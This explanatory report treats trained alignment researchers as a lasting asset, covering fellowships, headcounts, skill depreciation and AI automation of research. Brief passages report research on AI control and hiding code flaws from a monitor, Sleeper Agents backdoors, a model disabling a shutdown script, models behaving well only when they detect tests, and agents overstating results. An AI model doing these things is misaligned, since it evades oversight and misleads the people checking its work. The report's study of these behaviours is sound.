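# Trained AI alignment researchers as a lasting asset, and how many leave for capabilities work

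## What is the asset, and what makes it grow or shrink?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety work, which also includes evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour), security, governance and policy when these are aimed at severe risks from AI. Charitable funders, governments and AI companies pay for this work, including the training of researchers. A paper about one model may no longer be of interest once a newer model comes out, but its author can study the newer model and teach others to do the same. In that sense trained researchers are an asset that, like a stock of machinery, can grow, wear out or change hands. How much a funder gains from training someone depends on how long the skills stay useful and whether the person stays in safety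 work.

### What alignment researchers do

Much of the daily work looks like other machine-learning research: writing code, training or prompting models, measuring what they do, and writing up the results. Two kinds of project show what is particular to alignment.

In interpretability, researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. A researcher might record that activity while the model makes true statements and while it makes false ones as instructed, then fit a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The next step is to check whether the classifier still works on topics absent from its training data. If it does, a developer could start building a lie detector from it.

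In AI control, researchers assume that a capable model may be working against its users and design safeguards that would hold even if it were. They might give the model programming tasks, instruct it to hide flaws in the code, and have a weaker but more trusted model review it. They then measure how many flaws got past the reviewer and how much useful work the model still delivered.

Alignment researchers come from varied backgrounds. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, the participant list of one training programme, includes Girish Gupta and Ashwin Sreevatsa. Gupta, who studies the internal mechanisms of large AI systems, is a former investigative journalist with a background in theoretical physics. Sreevatsa used to be a software engineer at Google, and his projects include AI control.

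Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more able. Examples are pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and building stronger agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Alignment researchers use most of the same tools, and the two kinds of work are closely connected at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The training organisation MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that labs separate safety research from the job of building its results into products. Engineers in the second job have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and labs mostly fill these posts from their existing engineering staff. Skills therefore transfer in both directions, which makes it possible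 for alignment researchers to move to capabilities work.

### The usual route in

Most newcomers start with an introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. Many would have entered the field without a course. If the course made each of them only 10% more likely to join, which is the guide's illustrative guess, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers.

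The next step after the course is a fellowship, a funded programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. Fellowships have multiplied, and Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, catalogues those open to outsiders and notes that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Frontier labs also run some. For example, OpenAI opened a pilot for external researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. People who want to work in policy follow a similar route through a degree in economics or political science, campaign or government experience, and policy fellowships such as those of Horizon or IAPS.

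The last step is a job at a lab, a non-profit, a university or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some people do several fellowships first. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Jazon Szabo, who already had a doctorate in alignment from King's College London, had completed two technical fellowships, and was teaching BlueDot courses to the next intake.

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the main example of a fellowship. It began as a part-time project of Stanford students, and co-director Ryan Kidd calls it the largest in the field. The next cohort runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in 2026. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and provides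 a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on the technical tracks.

Getting into MATS takes months. Applicants submit written answers and two references, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage on the empirical track then take standardised assessments of research judgement and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding. Mentors interview and rank the remaining applicants, the applicants rank the mentors' projects, and a matching process determines the offers. The programme lasts twelve weeks, and MATS says that about three-quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of six to twelve months.

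MATS supported over 500 researchers between late 2021 and early 2026. The total must be well above that now, because the organisation planned a summer cohort of 120 and then added its first autumn cohort. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

Employers value fellowships partly as a chance to observe a candidate over time. The hiring managers in the MATS interviews said they could not risk hiring mistakes because they had so few senior people to supervise anyone who turned out to need help. They learned more from a trusted colleague who had worked with the applicant for three months than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

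### How many people there are

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong. Its author listed organisations and used each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and research output to make an informed guess at its number of full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one). The totals were 604 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, or about 1,100 in all. The author's estimate for 2022 had been 400.

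A curve fitted to the technical headcounts rises by 21% a year, and the author gives roughly 30% for the non-technical ones. These rates are less reliable than the total. The author assigned each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010, which the author concedes is probably too high. Inflated early headcounts make growth look slower than it was. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years works out to about 40% a year, but this overstates growth because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. The field as a whole probably grew by between 25% and 40% a year.

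The total is more likely too low than too high. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that if the pattern holds, the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the current count. That would put technical work alone at 900 to 1,200 people.

Figures for the labs support the same conclusion. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading companies and remarked that the people might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, gives the number as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and objects that nobody defined what counts as a safety job. The 2025 count has 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI, where Olson found two or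 three. Much of the gap between the two totals must come from definitions, but it equals a quarter of the whole field as counted.

BlueDot's figure also seems to conflict with the count. If nearly 1,000 of its former students hold full-time safety roles and the field has 1,100 people, then about nine in ten people in the field took a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger than 1,100 people or BlueDot defines a safety role much more broadly.

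In spring 2026, 80,000 Hours still relied on a figure of "over a thousand" for 2025 rather than a full count for 2026. At the fitted rates, the total would have reached about 1,380 by September 2026. The AI industry has been growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, so safety researchers can become a smaller share of the people working on AI even if their number rises every year.

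### Four things that change the stock

The asset is what alignment researchers can do, which a headcount doesn't measure. It grows when the field recruits researchers or they become more skilled, and shrinks when their skills lose value or they leave.

Recruitment adds people, and it isn't limited by the number of applicants. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post written from inside MATS, reports that applications from fellows grow 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the research talent at work grows only 1.25-fold. It attributes the gap to a shortage of people willing to found and run organisations. The MATS interviews put more weight on the shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors before supervision suffers. The two explanations are compatible, since a new organisation needs a senior person to lead it.

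Skill grows with practice, and fastest under someone who already has it. The interviewees said the hardest ability to find was research taste, which means picking a promising question, cutting it to a manageable size and deciding what to drop, all without constant guidance. Three months is often too short to tell who has it, let alone to teach it. Mentoring could also make the stock of researchers compound. A researcher who trains two others, each of whom later trains two more, adds far more to the stock than one who only publishes. But this works only if the trainees stay long enough to become mentors, and most of the field is young.

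Depreciation is the value a skill loses each year as newer systems or methods replace the ones it applied to. It happens even if nobody leaves. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected demand for junior people who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over that work. They expected judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable, so a researcher with both kinds of skill would see only the first lose value. These forecasts come from 23 conversations, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was.

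When a researcher leaves safety work, the field loses everything they know at once. This is called attrition, wherever they go next. The size of the loss depends heavily on who leaves. If a new graduate replaces a senior researcher, the headcount stays the same, but the team loses years of experience and probably a mentor, and next year's recruits will have fewer people to learn from.

Growth figures are net, so we can't tell from them how many people left. A field that grew from 1,000 people to 1,250 may have hired 250 and lost nobody, or hired 500 and lost 250. There is reason to think turnover is high. 80,000 Hours reports that the organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 more will complete fellowships outside research. At the fitted growth rates, the field would gain fewer than 300 people a year.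 Some of the difference is double counting, since people like Szabo pass through several programmes, and some is jobs that the 2025 count missed. The rest must be fellows who replaced people who left, are still looking for work, or went elsewhere.

### Where leavers go

Researchers who quit an alignment job have roughly five places to go.

| Destination | Still safety work? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
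| Capabilities work | No | The field loses a researcher, and an AI developer gains one who may speed up its models |
| A start-up | Depends on the product | Anything from a plain loss to a new employer of safety researchers |
| An independent evaluator | Yes | The old team is a person short; the field is not |
| Policy | Yes, if it concerns severe risks from AI | Technical research loses a person; government or a think tank gains technical knowledge |
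| Out of AI | No | The field loses a researcher, and no AI developer gains one |

An independent evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation that tests AI companies' models from outside those companies. Frontier labs have no row of their own because they hire for both safety and capabilities work, so you can't tell from the employer alone which kind of job a person has taken.

Adding the rows together gives a nearly useless number. Suppose two safety teams of twenty each lose five people in a year, so both report 25% attrition. All five from the first team join an evaluator and stay in the field, while all five from the second go to train larger models. The second team's departures leave the field five researchers short and may also speed up the work those researchers were meant to keep safe. If they had become schoolteachers instead, the field would have lost the same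 number of people without that acceleration.

The same care applies to a retention rate, which is the share of a defined group still in safety work at a stated time. MATS reports a rate of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026, but this doesn't show how the other 25% are divided among the categories in the table.

A tally of people who left research posts does not distinguish those who founded a safety organisation from those who left to sell a faster coding agent. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team. One of these, Apollo Research, had 19 people in the 2025 count, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

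## How much of a researcher's experience carries over when AI systems change?

An alignment researcher can stay in safety work for a whole career and still become less useful to it. Someone who spent 2022 learning the quirks of one language model now works with systems that behave very differently, and some of what they learned is no longer useful. Carry-over is the share of a researcher's skill that stays useful after such a change. It depends heavily on the skill. Knowledge of a programming library may last two years, while the habit of checking one's own results may last forty.

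### Five layers of skill

Knowledge of tools and codebases, such as programming libraries, a lab's internal software and the current way of running experiments, goes out of date fastest. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had presented a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*. They designed it as a drop-in replacement, so users had little to relearn. Other changes require more relearning. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS, in its late-2025 interviews with employers, that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Most of this knowledge probably loses its value within one to three years.

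Knowledge of a model type or research method stays useful for as long as people use that model or method. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so anyone who studied it closely then has been able to use that knowledge for almost a decade. Specialised methods are replaced sooner, perhaps every two to five years.

Experimental craft means designing a test that could prove you wrong, comparing a new method with a simple one, and ruling out other explanations for a result. Little of it is specific to AI, so it should remain useful for decades. This also helps explain why fellowships admit people from other sciences.

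Judgement about which questions matter also goes out of date slowly, but it can suddenly become unreliable because it depends on beliefs about what future AI systems will be like. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, even an experienced researcher may choose problems that nobody needs to solve.

Professional contacts keep most of their value when AI systems change. A researcher who has them knows whom to ask about a strange result and can find the next job more easily, since employers rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Contacts lose value when people leave the field or fall out of touch, which might take five or ten years.

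These timings are guesses. Economists have measured something similar in other professions.

### Which skills move with a worker

Economists use the term human capital for the skills that make a worker productive. The theory, which goes back to Gary Becker's work of 1964, usually separates general skills, which are useful in any job, from specific skills, which a worker loses on leaving a particular job. *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) added a category in between, task-specific skills, which are useful wherever the work involves a similar mix of tasks. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can use more of these skills than one who becomes a baker.

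In the simplest version of their model, every job combines analytical and manual tasks. If the analytical share is β in the old job and β′ in the new one, the worker keeps a fraction 1 − |β − β′| of the task-specific skill. A worker who moves from a job that is 75% analytical to one that is 50% analytical keeps three-quarters of that skill, and one who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none.

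Gathmann and Schönberg used surveys of German employees to measure how much occupations differ, and social security records to follow more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. Workers who lost a job and found another with similar requirements took a 12% pay cut, while those who had to move to a very different occupation lost almost three times as much. For university graduates, task-specific skill explained at least 40% of wage growth over ten years. The published version, *How general is human capital?* (2010), puts the contribution at up to 52% of overall wage growth.

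As with a change of occupation, how much skill carries over in a change of research direction depends on how similar the new work is. Someone who moves from interpretability to AI control still writes code, runs models and analyses the results, so most of the skill should carry over. A move into government policy is a bigger change. Policy employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how agencies or legislatures work, and that people learn this by working there rather than by reading.

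The skills that hold their value best within safety work are also the easiest to take to a capabilities team, which is awkward for funders of safety research.

### Technical careers, where the job itself changes

Gathmann and Schönberg studied people who changed occupation. An alignment researcher more often keeps the same job while its content changes, and Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, looked at that situation among graduates in the United States. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

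Deming and Noray analysed 22.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. The firm Burning Glass had collected the ads online and sorted their requirements into about 15,000 skills. A skill counted as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. It counted as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become five times rarer by 2019. The mix of firms that advertise online changed over those years, so they compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city.

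In 2019, 47% of ads for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% across all occupations and less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the 2007 ads for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. The average ad listed nine skills, so if each affected ad contained one obsolete skill, just under 2% of all the skills listed had become obsolete.

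People can also learn new skills when their old ones become obsolete. One of the obsolete skills was Adobe Flash, a tool for animated web pages. Deming and Noray cite research by Horton and Tambe, who found that demand for Flash collapsed after Apple stopped supporting it, but Flash programmers' wages held up because they quickly learned other skills.

Experienced workers had to do this relearning too. About 41% of ads in computing and engineering asked for new skills, whether the job was entry-level or required twelve years of experience. In other occupations, the share was 29% for entry-level jobs and 24% for jobs that required four or more years of experience.

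If workers must keep learning new tasks, each year of experience should add less to their pay. Deming and Noray tested this with census survey data on graduates aged 23 to 50. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees. People with other degrees who took computing or engineering jobs began with a pay premium near 40%, which halved within a decade. For engineering graduates who worked in other fields, the premium grew.

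Among computer science and engineering graduates, 59% worked in computing or engineering at age 26 and 41% at age 50, with moves into non-technical management accounting for nearly all of the drop. The most able graduates left sooner. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to have a technical job at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34. Deming and Noray attribute this to fast learners gaining most in careers where what they learn accumulates. If the same is true of alignment, constant change in methods could push out the researchers the field most wants to keep.

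Their model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. Pay in year *t* is proportional to

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where H is the skill a worker brings from education, *a* is the amount learned each year and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Take H = 1 and *a* = 0.2, purely as an illustration. If 2% of tasks change each year, a worker with ten years' experience is about 2.5 times as productive as a beginner. If 10% change, productivity peaks after four or five years at 18% above the starting level, and after ten years it is only 5% above.

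That is probably too pessimistic for alignment research. The formula discounts last year's learning as heavily as what the worker learned at university. If each year's learning instead starts to lose value only once the worker has acquired it, the same 10% rate leaves the worker about 65% more productive after ten years.

The earnings evidence mainly compares people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so older engineers may earn a smaller premium partly because they trained in another era. Wages also reflect what employers will pay for, which can differ from what helps a research field. Even so, average earnings rose quickly with age for graduates of every kind, so experience still had value in technical jobs, though changing skills made it less profitable.

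### Depreciation rates and half-lives

A depreciation rate puts a number on the loss. If a skill loses value continuously at a rate δ per year, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−δt). Setting that fraction to one half gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / δ ≈ 0.693 / δ

A skill that depreciates at 10% a year loses half its value in about seven years. Some cost-effectiveness models of AI safety discount research by 20% a year, but that rate applies to when the research happens, not how fast skills decay.

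Suppose half of a researcher's value lies in knowledge of tools, which depreciates at 30% a year (a half-life of 2.3 years), and half in judgement, which depreciates at 5% (a half-life of 13.9 years). Both rates are illustrative; nobody has measured them. After three years without any new learning, the researcher keeps 41% of the tool knowledge and 86% of the judgement, or 63% of the total value. After ten years, the researcher keeps 5% of the tool knowledge and 61% of the judgement, or 33% of the total.

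Researchers lose their perishable skills early, and what remains is mostly durable, so the overall rate of loss falls from 17.5% a year at the start to about 7% by year ten. Applying the average of the two rates, 17.5%, to all of a researcher's experience for the full ten years would leave only 17%, about half the correct figure. Projecting forward the losses seen in a single upheaval would also be far too pessimistic.

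The starting mix matters just as much:

| Starting mix (illustrative) | Value left after 3 years | Value left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% tools, 20% judgement | 50% | 16% |
| 50% tools, 50% judgement | 63% | 33% |
| 20% tools, 80% judgement | 77% | 50% |

Someone just out of a fellowship is probably nearer the top row, and a senior researcher nearer the bottom row. Real researchers keep learning, but if 30% of their tool knowledge goes out of date each year, they must take time from their research to replace it.

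### From ideal agents to language models

Alignment research has already changed enough to test these ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s on mathematical theories of ideal agents. Its researchers asked, for example, how a perfect reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Then language models became the most capable AI systems, and most alignment researchers turned to experiments on them. In early 2024, MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication.

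The career of Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, shows what could carry over. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2019 with Hubinger as first author, described how an AI system whose aims differed from its developers' might behave well during training only to preserve those aims. At Anthropic, Hubinger led the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger also co-authored *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presented a way to turn a model's internal activity into readable text.

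In this case, the research question carried over almost intact, and the practical work of training and testing language models was new. A specialist in the mathematics of ideal reasoning would have had less to reuse. We can't infer the average from one successful career, though. Theorists whose skills did not transfer are less likely to appear on later papers, so judging by familiar names overestimates how much carried over.

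### The retreat from full explanation in interpretability

Interpretability offers better evidence, because two teams changed direction and published their reasons. Both had hoped to explain neural networks more or less completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Individual neurons were the obvious parts to study, but they often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a small number of active "features" and rebuild the original activity from them. They hoped each feature would stand for one recognisable concept.

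Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged its progress largely by how accurately the features reconstructed the model's original activations. Neel Nanda, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), admitted to having learned little in the first half of that year. Nobody could say how low the reconstruction error had to be before the features were useful. The team learned more once it tried the technique on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or alter.

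In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems by their importance for safety and try the simplest method first. In one investigation in this style, researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

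That work required experimental skill, but no sparse autoencoders or access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind points out that designing a careful edit to a prompt is similar to designing an experiment on a model's internals, because both require the researcher to consider what else could explain the result.

Skill in working with models' internals also kept its value. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved accordingly. Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting the difference while the model ran partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this much simpler method.

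Google DeepMind concludes that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. The examples support this for experimental skills and for work with model internals, but expertise in sparse autoencoders lost much of its value within about two years. The team also learned from that disappointment to ask early what a measure of progress is good for, which improved its judgement. This is close to a best case for transfer, though, because the researchers kept their employer and their colleagues. The team is also recruiting for its new direction, so it has reason to stress how much of the old one still applies.

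Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift. Joshua Batson was one of five people who set out its priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), when its main aim was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that by December 2026 the emphasis had moved to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written part may miss problems. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

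Batson and Lindsey worked with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on a method for turning a language model's internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of the activity, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

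Anyone who had trained sparse autoencoders would recognise the design, since both methods compress a model's activity into something readable and then try to rebuild the activity from it. But they would have had to learn how to train language models to do this by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate reconstruction.

Skills can also regain value after they seem to have lost it. Nick Cammarata studied neurons in early image models and came to believe that they were hopelessly tangled. He has since returned to them, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he argued that the field had misread its early evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as at what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled,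 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read those contributions with the new Jacobian lens, so they were combining the old approach with a new tool. A constant depreciation rate can't represent a recovery like this, because it would have written off Cammarata's early experience a few years before it became useful again.

### What employers say they lack

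The 23 interviews by MATS give mixed evidence on whether employers hire for judgement, which may outlast knowledge of tools. MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and support other people's research. Most technical employers wanted Iterators at the time, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, in line with their forecasts about automation.

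Employers also complained of gaps in practical skills. They wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, coordinate across teams, and judge whether code needs to last or can be thrown away. Knowledge of one company's codebase is one of the least durable skills, but the ability to learn a new one quickly should last. Some employers suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to practise on. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let employers screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

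A training programme therefore has to balance what gets its fellows hired this year against what will still be useful in ten years. MATS prioritises "durable capacity", meaning people who become more independent over time and eventually mentor others.

The interviews are weak evidence for ranking skills. John Teichman conducted and analysed all of them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to few people in governance, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. We mostly can't tell how many of the 23 held a given view. A skill can also be scarce without being durable. Employers may struggle to find good judgement because it takes years to acquire, whether or not it stays useful when AI systems change.

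MATS does not report how much of their earlier knowledge experienced hires still used. The closest evidence is the careers of the engineers Deming and Noray studied and the interpretability teams' accounts of themselves, but neither directly measures how much of alignment researchers' experience carries over.

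## Is human research experience still worth building when AI does much of the research?

Researchers can learn new methods when their old ones go out of date, but that is little use if AI systems then do the work better and for less money. This may happen soon, in which case training people now would yield only a few years of useful work. Alternatively, AI may take over the parts of research it does well and make people more valuable for the parts it does badly, such as choosing questions and checking results.

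### How direction and review can limit output

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. The researcher spends 20 choosing the question, planning the test and checking the result, and 80 writing code and running experiments. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and the researcher finishes about 3.6 times as many projects. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the project still takes 20.8 hours. However fast the coding and experiments become, the researcher can't finish more than five times as many projects as before.

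Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

which can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Running several projects at once reaches that ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

Now suppose experience makes the researcher twice as fast at direction and review, so they take 10 hours instead of 20:

| Coding and experiments | Hours per project | Hours with the faster researcher | Gain in output |
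|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 90 | 11% |
| 10 times faster | 28 | 18 | 56% |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 | 10.8 | 93% |

The same improvement in human skill is worth five to eight times as much once AI does the rest of the research, which is the best argument for continuing to train people as automation advances.

It assumes that AI leaves direction and review to people. If AI takes over 15 of those 20 hours as well, the ceiling rises from five times to twenty, and each remaining human hour supports more research than before. Once AI also does the last five hours better, the researcher adds nothing. Both hypotheses therefore predict that judgement becomes more valuable at first, so seeing this happen now doesn't tell us which one will be right in 2030.

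Another reason to keep people involved in alignment research is that a model may be working against its users. A developer who takes this premise of AI control seriously can't let such a model choose the safety experiments and approve the results. Some human review may therefore remain even after models become better reviewers, though weaker, more trusted models could do part of the work.

### How much of the work AI already does

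In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) focuses on the first measure. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

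Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the ratings may be too high. The percentage also depends on how one divides research into tasks. The research group Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and warned that it might have missed some. The steep rise over six months is probably more informative than the percentage itself.

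AI does a much larger share of the coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code now takes little effort to produce, so people write more code that hardly matters.

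In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in alignment research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

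Anthropic also ran a test of something closer to judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the human's step or the model's was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human did poorly.

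### Where agents still fall short

AI has done much worse in tests of complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, respectively, and overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

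The target was hard, since most human attempts at a new training method probably fail too, and a test on one invention can't show how agents would do on others. But the inflated write-ups affect the value of human experience whatever the score, because a supervisor who can't tell a 2% result from a good one gains little from an agent that produces ten reports a day.

A second test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at how agents fail. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each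 question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

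The agents went wrong after the first experiments. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. The AI reviewers they asked for criticism raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study.

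So the agents had plenty of ideas but couldn't tell when a test was strong enough to rule one out, which criticisms were fatal, or when to start again. Those abilities are part of experimental craft and judgement, the layers of skill that should also last longest when methods change.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study used only two papers, and that the graders knew AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, which could have influenced their work.

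Newer models also still fall short of human employees in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How tight the human bottleneck is

If people were severely holding research back, AI could not have sped it up much. The best evidence that it has is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup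 from growing.

A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. A model's capability depends on its training computation as well as on better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which in a standard economic model makes output proportional to

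√(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up would be impossible in the example with 20 hours of direction and review, where the most possible was fivefold. If the speed-up is tenfold, either the part that only people can do was never more than a tenth of the work, or AI already does some of it. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and outsiders can't check the doubling behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

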